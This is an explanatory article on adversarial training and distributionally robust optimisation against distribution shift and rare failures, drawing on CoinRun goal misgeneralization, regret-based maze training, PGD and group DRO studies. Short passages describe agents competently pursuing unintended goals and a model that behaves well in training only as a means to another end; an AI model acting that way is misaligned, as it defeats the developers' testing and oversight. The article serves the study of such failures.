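# Adversarial training as a defence against distribution shift, and its limits for rare failures

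## Distribution shift, rare failures and the adversarial training loop

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model more reliable. Developers search for inputs on which the model performs badly, train it on those inputs, and repeat. The method addresses a weakness of ordinary training, which aims for good average performance on a set of examples and so gives little assurance about inputs that are missing or very rare in that set. This weakness matters under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in deployment differ from those it was trained on. It also matters for rare failures, which are unacceptable outputs that occur on such a small share of inputs that ordinary training and testing seldom or never reveal them.

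The standard small example comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts on the far left and must get past deadly obstacles to a single coin on the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error guided by reward. They then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes what the agent had learned better than "reach the coin" or "reach the wall".

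Raw scores can hide this because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Shah, Varma and colleagues also repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

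This shift was easy to train for once someone had thought of it. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. The original 100,000 levels had varied in layout and difficulty, but this had not helped because none of the variation concerned the coin's position. A shift is anticipated, in this sense, if the developers included that kind of shift in the training variations or the search, and unanticipated otherwise.

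### What an average leaves open

Ordinary training takes n examples, each an input x with a correct output y, and adjusts the model f to minimise the average loss, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where loss is a number that grows with the size of the error. This average covers only the training examples. Shah and colleagues note that two settings of a model's parameters can both do well on the training data but give different outputs on other inputs. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some patterns over others, and on chance factors such as the random starting values.

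Sometimes the training data does not determine which behaviour would be right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way. Training had not separated colour from shape, so it left open whether this choice was a mistake. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients, then finds a vase in the way in deployment. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to predict such outcomes from the training procedure, and compares over 100 training pipelines on more than 250 unfamiliar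 environments each.

Including the awkward inputs in the sample does not help much if there are too few of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect. For example, suppose a mouse is trained in mazes where the cheese usually sits in the top-left corner but sits somewhere else in a share α of the levels. Each level is scored from 0 to 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing on the usual levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training also stops short of the optimum by some small amount ε. If α is no bigger than ε, the mouse that always runs to the corner can count as fully trained.

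The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it also happened in the experiments. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels failed in two of three maze games until about 10% of the levels revealed the difference, and in the third until about 1% did. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore doesn't hold in general.

### Kinds of shift, and failures that were there all along

Statisticians describe the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and correct outputs Y, which factors as P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y). They name each type of distribution shift after the factor that changes.

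In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes, while the right output for a given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. In label shift, the mix of correct outputs P(Y) changes, while the inputs that go with each output look the same as before. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) mentions preventive medicine, which makes an infection less common without altering how infected patients present. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer, as when a website rewrites its rules on what users may post. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift* (2025) considers this perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, since P(Y|X)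 is what a supervised model estimates.

Moving the coin is a covariate shift, because the reward for reaching it stays the same and only the scenes change. Adversarial training applies mainly to covariate shifts. An adversary can generate any number of strange inputs, but if the right answers have changed since the developers wrote them down, training on more inputs with the old answers reinforces the error.

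Plaut argues that many safety failures result from distribution shift. A deployed system presumably behaved acceptably in training, so if it then fails, something about deployment must be different. His examples include networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on those from other hospitals, and a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk. He grants an exception for failures that were also possible in the training environment but went unseen because they were rare.

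*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why failures can appear in deployment but not in testing. Deployment queries may come from a different distribution than test queries, and there are far more of them. A test set holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed language model processes billions a day, so testing can miss rare failures even if the distributions match exactly. If each query has an independent probability p of producing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million failure, this is about 0.1% over a thousand test queries and more than 99.99% over ten million deployment queries. Language models also usually sample their answers at random, which adds another source of chance. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*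 (2026), a model that passes for safe can have a small probability of giving harmful answers, which would still appear at the scale of deployment.

Solving either distribution shift or rare failures leaves the other problem in place. OpenAI's deployment simulation addresses much of the shift by testing models on prompts that resemble real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation cannot reliably measure a behaviour once it is rare enough. Test scores can be extrapolated to estimate the worst case in a much larger deployment, but the estimate goes wrong when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried such a forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and the forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested.

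The causes also compound. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that a failure's rarity depends on the distribution, so a shift, whether adversarial or accidental, can make a negligible failure frequent.

### The loop

Adversarial training tries to find such inputs before deployment does. It runs in four steps.

1. The developers declare the variations. They fix a perturbation set, the changes to an input that the search may make, such as new coin positions or a rewording of a prompt. Deployment may bring a change that nobody put in the set.
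2. An adversary, which can be an algorithm, a person or another model, searches the set for inputs on which the model does badly. It may miss some, and the rarer they are the likelier that is.
3. A failure detector, again a person, a rule or a model, decides which outputs count as failures. It may pass real failures, or flag harmless outputs that then distort the training.
4. The developers train the model on the failures, and the search starts again. The model may improve on those particular inputs and still fail on others much like them.

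Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a loop of this kind on their mazes. Their adversary keeps a store of levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's current score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is outside the corner, so those levels accumulate in the store and make up a growing share of the training. In the corner game, the adversarial methods all worked when only 1% of the underlying levels had the cheese elsewhere, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. The best method, which had a flexible adversary and an exact calculation of regret, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

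It also failed in some cases. One adversary could only replay levels it had already drawn at random, so it had no revealing levels to replay if none came up. Another could edit levels, and it prevented the failure even when the original distribution contained no revealing levels, provided that its permitted edits could create them. Its success therefore depended again on the declaration in step 1. In a game of keys and chests, the problem was a biased estimate of regret. Without an exact calculation, the researchers estimated the best possible score on a level by the highest score the agent had ever reached there. Where chests were scarce, the agent seldom reached a high score by luck, so its poor play looked close to the best available. With this biased estimate, the more flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

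These environments are small, and the study makes two favourable assumptions: that developers can train on revealing levels once they have them, and that the reward is correct on those levels. Under these assumptions, a worst-case objective protects in theory against any shift among the declared levels, but no others. The space to search is far larger for language models. The talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* calls it "beyond hyper-astronomically large" and predicts a permanent gap between the failures developers identify and those they do not foresee.

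### Which failures, and why search for them

The harm from a missed failure depends partly on what the model does when it fails. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that failed in two different ways. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a companion bot that always took the correct order in training. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included those penalties and it would have incurred almost none by standing still.

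Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished benign from malign failures in 2018. A failure is benign if the system does not cope with a new situation, and malign if the system still acts competently but toward an unintended objective. The CoinRun agent's failure is malign, even though the game is harmless, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the agent's failure to explain how models become misaligned. Langosco and colleagues worry more about malign failures because incompetence leads to accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong objective can steer into arbitrarily bad states.

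The distinction is sometimes unclear. *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical model that does not classify a shooting as an injury. The model may lack an adequate concept of injury, or it may have the concept but pursue some other goal. It may also have the concept but have learned to count only sword and knife injuries, because nearly all its examples involved those weapons. The post's author is unsure how to classify this third case.

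The same post gives four reasons for adversarial training, which call for different kinds of search. A model may have learned a crude heuristic that happens to fit the data, like an image classifier that relies on high-frequency noise. Any input on which the heuristic and the intended rule give different answers is then useful, however trivial the error. A commenter explains more precisely that the data holds constant something the developers meant to leave open, such as how they preprocessed the pictures of dogs, and the adversary varies it again. A model may also behave well in training only as a means to some other end, in which case the search has to create a fake version of the situation in which the model would stop behaving well.

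The remaining two reasons concern models that behave as intended in nearly all situations. The first is that a hostile party or a freak input may trigger misaligned behaviour. The second is that the model may lack competence in some situation, as when a driving system fails to recognise an oncoming car. For both, the post recommends searching for the most consequential failures. This is harder than in the mouse example, because cheese in almost any wrong place will teach the mouse about cheese, whereas a search for the scene that makes a car crash has to find that scene or one similar enough for the training to generalise.

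## The training objective and the set of shifts it covers

The loop of search and repair is a practical attempt to solve a precise mathematical problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem as follows:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x and y are an input and its correct output, and E is the average over the data. S is the perturbation set, and δ is one change in it. The inner maximisation is a search for the change that raises the loss on a given example the most. The outer minimisation is a search for the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. If S contains only "no change", the formula reduces to ordinary training.

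For images, Mądry and colleagues allow every pixel to change by at most a small amount ε, so S is a box around each picture. If the worst loss in the box is low enough, no change in the box can make the model misclassify the picture, however an attacker searches for one. This guarantee does not cover changes outside the box.

The formula also keeps the old label y for the changed input, so S should contain only changes that don't alter the right answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compares adversarial training to asking a person to label new inputs, except that a simple rule copies the label from a nearby input instead. This rule is safe for tiny changes in brightness, but it would be wrong for moving the coin in CoinRun, because that changes which way the character should go.

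### How the search and the update work

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast, single-step way to search the box. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel would raise the loss, and then move every pixel by the full ε in that direction. The method works because many tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output can shift by ε × m × n, which is large when n is large.

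On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way. When they trained the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and altered images, its error rate on altered images fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, giving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they seldom produce a difficult input.

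Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with many smaller ones. Their method, projected gradient descent, runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point in the box around the input x.
2. Move each coordinate by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the point has left the box, move it back to the nearest point inside. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. Adjust the model's weights to lower the loss on the input found, with the original label y.

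On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" searches for the worst input by taking 40 gradient steps of size 0.01 within a box of ε = 0.3 around each image. It then updates the network to lower the loss at the input it found. This update relies on Danskin's theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, lowering the loss at the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. Those conditions don't quite hold, because the networks are not smooth and the search finds only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

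A linear classifier with weights (2, −1) illustrates the procedure. For an input (x₁, x₂), it outputs +1 if 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. The input (1, 0.5), whose correct label is +1, gives 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. This value is the margin, and the output is correct as long as the margin is positive.

Suppose each coordinate may move by up to 0.3. The worst change lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, which gives (0.7, 0.8) and a margin of 0.6. In general, the margin of a linear classifier can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, here 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The one-step method finds this point exactly, because the gradient of a linear model has the same signs everywhere. Projected gradient descent also reaches it. With steps of 0.2 from a random start at (1.1, 0.4), it moves to (0.9, 0.6) and then (0.7, 0.8). The next step would lead to (0.5, 1.0), which is outside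 the box, so the projection returns it to (0.7, 0.8).

The update then adds a small multiple of this input to the weights. If the multiple is 0.1, the weights become (2.07, −0.92) and the worst margin in the box rises from 0.6 to about 0.71.

Shifting the first coordinate by −0.8 and leaving the second unchanged gives the point (0.2, 0.5). The original classifier misclassifies this point with a margin of −0.1, and the updated classifier still misclassifies it, with a margin of about −0.05. Further training may happen to fix this error, but the objective does not require it to, because a change of 0.8 is not in S.

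### Whether the search finds the worst input

The inner problem is much harder for a neural network, because the loss can have many separate peaks within the box and a method that climbs uphill may stop at a low one. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, show that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common unit whose response has a sharp corner. No known method therefore solves every case in reasonable time.

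Mądry and colleagues argue that the search works well in practice. For several images, they started the search from 100,000 random points in the box. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based method would find inputs with much higher loss.

They also acknowledge that an isolated, much higher peak could exist. If the starting points leading to such a peak fill one hundred-thousandth of the box, there is about a 37% chance that 100,000 random starts would all miss it. Training makes far fewer attempts per image, since it uses one random start each time the image comes up.

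Adversarial training can fail if the search for perturbations is too weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on one-step perturbations with a large ε, it learned to handle the narrow range of images that this method produces, but had no robustness to projected gradient descent. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against projected gradient descent assigned every image to the same class.

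With a large enough network and the stronger search, their MNIST model classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The accuracies under attack are upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy, because they were measured only against particular attacks.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the inner problem as a search for the worst distribution over perturbations. This problem is linear for any model, and in one version the solution has an explicit formula. In one limit, however, the distribution puts all its weight on the perturbation with the highest loss, which was hard to find in the original problem.

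### From changed inputs to changed distributions

The objective so far changes each example separately, whereas distribution shift is a change in the whole population of inputs. Distributionally robust optimisation deals with such changes directly. It replaces the single data distribution with an uncertainty set 𝒬, which contains every distribution that the developers want to guard against:

minimise over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ loss(θ; x, y) ]

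Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must decide how many papers to stock, knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The uncertainty set then contains every distribution with that mean and variance. Very different distributions can share both numbers, so the set includes many that past data would rule out. Later researchers therefore used sets of all distributions within some distance of the observed data.

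One such distance is the Wasserstein distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of sand. A chosen function, often the squared distance, measures each grain's move from one input to another. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average of this measure over all the ways to turn one pile into the other. The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within distance ρ of the data.

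Sinha and colleagues set the transport cost of changing a label to infinity, so only inputs can move and their ball contains only covariate shifts. If deployment changes the correct label for an input, no radius is large enough to include that change.

Since ρ limits the average cost, an adversary can move some inputs further than others. With squared distance as the cost and ρ = 0.01, it could move every input by 0.1, 1% of inputs by 1, or one input in 10,000 by 10. In the linear example, moving the input's first coordinate by 0.8 has a cost of 0.64. If all inputs were like that one, the ball would include a distribution in which about 1.6% of them had moved that far and the model got them wrong.

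Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, explain that this objective is identical to that of Mądry and colleagues if ρ limits the largest single move instead of the average move. When ρ limits the average, the adversary is strictly stronger, because it can make smaller changes to images that are easily misclassified and larger changes to the others.

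Although this flexibility seems to suit rare failures, in which a few inputs are very unlike the rest, the objective still depends only on each distribution's average loss. If every failure has a loss of at least 1, a worst-case average loss of 0.01 rules out failure rates above 1% anywhere in the ball, but not a failure rate of 0.1%.

### The penalised procedure and its certificate

Nobody can check all the distributions in a Wasserstein ball one by one. Sinha and colleagues use a dual form, an equivalent problem that is easier to handle:

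max over P within distance ρ of P₀: E_P[loss] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P₀[φ(z₀)] }

φ(z₀) = max over z of { loss(θ; z) − γ × cost(z, z₀) }

P₀ is the distribution the data came from, and z₀ is one example from it. γ sets the size of the penalty for movement. The left side ranges over whole distributions, while the right side moves one example at a time and subtracts the penalty for the move from the increase in loss.

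The training procedure fixes the penalty parameter γ rather than a particular radius ρ. For each example it draws, it uses gradient ascent to increase the loss minus the penalty, then updates the model's weights using the altered example. In the experiments, it took 15 ascent steps per example, and training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

If γ is large enough, gradient ascent can reliably maximise the loss minus the penalty. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L for each unit of movement in the input. If γ is greater than L, subtracting the penalty curves the objective downward more than the loss can curve it upward. The objective then has a single peak, and gradient ascent leads to it.

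The same condition keeps the search near the starting example. The peak lies no further away than the size of the loss gradient at that example, divided by γ − L. An example where the loss is almost flat therefore hardly moves, even if the model fails badly some distance away. The search always misses such a failure because the penalty for moving that far outweighs the increase in loss. Lowering γ would extend the search, but the single peak may then disappear. Sinha and colleagues say that for small γ their method becomes a heuristic like the others, and it did worse than them against large perturbations.

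So although the Wasserstein ball includes distributions in which a few inputs have moved a long way, the dependable version of the training explores only the neighbourhood of the training examples. The certificate covers the distant distributions too, but loosely. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the draw of n training examples, the following holds for every radius ρ:

worst expected loss within ρ ≤ γρ + (average of φ over the training examples) + εₙ(t)

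The last term accounts for having only a sample of the data. It shrinks as n grows and is larger for more complex models. Suppose that γ is 2 and the average of φ is 0.05. Without the sampling term, the bound is 0.07 at a radius of 0.01 and 2.05 at a radius of 1. If the loss from a failure is about 1, the bound at the larger radius is correct but too large to be useful.

The certificate assumes that the training examples are independent draws from P₀ and that the loss has an upper limit. It also requires the true value of φ, because a search that stops below the peak gives too low a value, and the resulting figure may no longer be a valid bound. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs. Even so, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images in their MNIST experiment.

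They plotted the certificate against the worst-case test loss they could measure, and the two were close near the level of robustness reached in training. The plots leave out the sampling term, which they concede may be too large to be practical in security-critical applications. They suggest instead applying the dual form to a set of test examples, which bounds the loss under perturbations of those examples without the sampling term.

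### Sets that only reweight the data

Another family of uncertainty sets keeps the inputs fixed and changes only how often each one occurs. The distance is then an f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and depends on the ratio of each input's probability in the new distribution to its probability in the old one. An adversary with such a set makes difficult examples more frequent.

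Reweighting can't introduce new inputs. If the old distribution gives an input zero probability, the f-divergence to any distribution that gives it positive probability is infinite. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, note that sets defined by an f-divergence therefore cannot represent adversarial inputs, which lie outside the original data. Reweighting can raise the share of night scenes in a driving dataset from 1% to half, but it can't add them to a dataset that has none. Similarly, reweighting the original CoinRun levels could not have produced a level with the coin in a new place.

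An uncertainty set that only reweights the training data can also be too broad. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that a general f-divergence ball can make a model overly pessimistic, because the worst distribution in it may be implausible. They instead divide the training data into named groups and define the uncertainty set as every mixture of these groups. The worst mixture always puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so training minimises the loss of the worst group. This method is called group DRO.

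Their best-known dataset, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can classify most images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. The researchers ran similar tests on CelebA, where the task is to classify hair colour in celebrity photographs and blond men are rare. They also used MultiNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another and words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

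At first, group DRO made little difference on two of the three datasets. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the rare groups, so the worst group's training loss was already close to zero and could hardly be reduced further. The networks failed only on new examples from the rare groups. Group DRO worked once the researchers stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by strongly penalizing large weights or ending training early.

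Accuracy on the worst group of test examples:

| Dataset | Limit on fitting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

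These gains reduced average accuracy only slightly. But the developers had to know the misleading clue beforehand and label every training example by group, so the method guards only against shifts they anticipate. A small group of training examples also represents its kind poorly. In the Waterbirds model with a strong weight penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points from training to test in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Low worst-case training loss is therefore least reliable as evidence of how a model will perform on the rarest inputs.

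An adversary can also both move inputs and reweight them. Birrell and Shen study uncertainty sets that allow both changes, in which training concentrates on the hardest perturbed examples. They cite earlier experiments in which adding reweighting improved robustness.

### Reaching for unseen domains

Small pixel changes will not turn a black-and-white digit into a house number on a coloured wall. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) adapt the penalised procedure in two ways to try to prepare a model for this larger kind of shift when the training data come from only one source.

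The method measures the distance between images by the activations of the network's last hidden layer, not by their pixels, in the hope that two images with similar activations show the same thing however different their pixels are. The adversary may then change an image's appearance a great deal as long as the activations stay similar. The perturbed images keep their original labels.

Second, training proceeds in rounds. Each round makes perturbed copies of the images, adds them to the training set and trains the model on the enlarged set. The next round starts from the latest copies, so the images can move further from the originals than they could in one short search.

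Volpi and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 10,000 MNIST images and tested it on four other collections. It was more accurate than an ordinarily trained classifier on house numbers from street photographs, synthetic digits, and MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, but less accurate on USPS, a set of postal digits that look very like MNIST. They explain that their method searches for hard images far from the training data, so it does not explore the nearby region where USPS lies. A worst-case objective over a wide set of shifts can therefore make a model worse under a mild one.

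They also tested the method on simulated street scenes, where the model labels each part of the image. Models trained with the method on one place and type of weather mostly did better in other conditions than models trained ordinarily. The gain was always statistically significant when the training images showed night scenes, because ordinary training had made the models depend on darkness.

The penalty weight γ again determines how far the images move, but developers have no principled way to set it. The target domain is unknown, so they can't compare values on held-out data from it. Volpi and colleagues instead train several models with different values and, for each test image, use the model that is most confident. This is a heuristic, and a model can be confident and wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when their adversarially trained network misclassified an altered image, its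 average confidence was still 81.4%.

This kind of search is also poorly suited to finding errors in which the model ignores something important. It holds the label fixed and looks for changes that affect the model's output when they should not. Altering a feature that the model ignores does not increase the loss, even if the alteration should change the answer.

### Varying the environment

Reinforcement learning avoids the fixed-label problem because the environment supplies a reward for whatever the agent does. When the coin moves, the best action changes and so does the reward. Developers can therefore vary things that affect the best action, as long as the reward stays correct.

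The simplest way to train for a range of shifts is domain randomisation. Volpi and colleagues describe it as creating many random renderings in a simulator, in the hope that the real world will look like one of them. Developers might vary colours, lighting or camera angles. The method needs a simulator, and because it optimises average performance over the random draws, rare variations have little influence, as in ordinary training.

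An adversary can instead choose the environments on which the agent does badly. One formal version is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the rewards, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Sinha and colleagues explain that the robust version uses a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward under the worst of them. This could prepare a robot for a floor that might be more slippery than the simulated one.

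An adversary that builds whole levels to minimise reward may choose a maze in which walls surround the cheese. Every agent scores zero there, so the agent learns nothing from it. The regret measure that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for their mazes avoids this, because the best possible score in that maze is also zero, which makes the regret zero. Their objective is still min-max, with training minimising the highest regret that the adversary can find on any level. The uncertainty set contains every distribution over the levels that the adversary can reach. A low worst-case regret means that the agent does nearly as well as possible on each of those levels, however rare it is. This protects rare cases better than a bound on an average does, but the maze experiments showed that it still depends on which levels are permitted and on estimating regret accurately.

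### What recent theory adds

Recent work has extended the guarantees to more kinds of uncertainty set. Birrell and Shen consider sets that let a perturbed input leave the usual box, with a penalty, if an especially damaging input lies just outside. They prove that the lowest worst-case loss achievable on n training examples is probably close to the lowest achievable on the full population. They assume, among other things, that the loss is bounded and does not change too abruptly with the input.

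Such guarantees require a very large amount of data for rare failures. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n examples, the chance that the sample value is off in a given direction by more than ε plus a term for the model's complexity is at most exp(−2ε²n). With 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this chance is less than one in 20,000. Reducing ε to one in a million with 95% confidence would require about 1.5 trillion examples under the same bound. The theorem also concerns the best possible solution of the training problem, which gradient-based training may not find.

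Other researchers build the uncertainty set with a generative model, so that the worst cases resemble real data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. It shows that the inner search gets close to the worst distribution in the set after enough steps, if the diffusion model fits well enough. It offers only a local guarantee for the whole min-max problem and says that a global one is usually difficult to prove. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also proves that the inner search converges under certain assumptions. Its proof that search and training converge together requires the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped) in the quantities being optimised, but the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights.

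Guarantees also weaken as the distribution shift grows. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) applies adversarial training to a control problem, estimating the region that a moving system will stay inside. In tests on shifted distributions within a known Wasserstein distance, the system left the region less often than the theoretical limit allowed, but that limit can become much looser for significantly different distributions.

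A model with a low worst-case loss will therefore perform well, as measured by the training objective, across the set of changes or distributions that the developers specified. This holds only to the extent that the inner search has found the worst cases in that set and the training data represents the population. Only experiments can show whether the model is also robust to shifts outside the set.

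## How far robustness carries over in image classifiers

Training on one declared set of changes may also help against others, for instance if the network learns to rely on shapes instead of faint pixel patterns. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers. Several large comparisons appeared between 2019 and 2023, mostly using CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

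### From one kind of perturbation to another

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks against one kind of perturbation and tested them against the rest. They used a 100-class subset of ImageNet and five kinds of perturbation, each with its own size limit ε:

- **L∞:** each pixel value may change by at most ε. This is the box that Mądry and colleagues used.
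- **L2:** the squares of all the changes may add up to at most ε², so a few pixels can change a lot if the others hardly change.
- **L1:** the absolute changes may add up to at most ε, which allows even more concentrated changes.
- **JPEG:** the JPEG format describes small patches of an image by coefficients, and each coefficient may change by at most ε.
- **Elastic:** the image may warp smoothly, as if printed on rubber.

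Each kind of attack came in six or seven sizes, making 32 attacks in total. The tests used more search steps than training did, so that a network would not look robust just because the search had stopped early.

Robustness to elastic warping carried over poorly. Training on elastic attacks of size 4 and above generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of those sizes and lowered it against every other kind of attack. L2 training carried over better than L∞ training, with slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the others.

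Such comparisons depend on the perturbation sizes chosen, because a large perturbation of one kind will look more dangerous than a small one of another. Kang and colleagues showed this by deliberately choosing mismatched size ranges, which made the L1 and elastic attacks seem stronger than they were. They therefore drew only conclusions that held across the whole range of sizes.

Several of the same researchers then built a benchmark for held-out attacks, which developers use for testing but not for training. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) describes the first version. The benchmark scores a network by its average accuracy over several sizes of an attack, relative to the accuracy of a network trained against that attack. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as the one trained against the attack.

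By this measure, robustness did not transfer broadly, and more training could weaken the transfer. As the researchers hardened a network against L∞ perturbations, its robustness to L1 perturbations rose at first and then fell, while its L∞ robustness stayed about the same. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have missed the fall in L1 robustness.

The 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) has a much larger benchmark, with 19 attacks, eight of which make up the main score. Each attack adds or changes something recognisable, and projected gradient descent then adjusts its details to do the most damage. For example, "snow" adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes, "wood" overlays rings like those in timber, and "kaleidoscope" adds coloured polygons. The researchers also ran a study with people to check that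 the altered images still showed the same thing.

The score is now the average accuracy over the eight attacks. The table compares it with accuracy on unaltered images and under an L∞ attack that can change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and the last three rows show newer designs.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | L∞ attack | Eight held-out attacks |
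|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training (size 5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The first version stressed how little robustness transfers, whereas the later one reports that adversarial training increases robustness. The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Partial transfer leaves a network less robust than one trained on the attack used in the test, but more robust than an undefended network, which gets almost everything wrong. The later version also uses a different and more varied set of attacks, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

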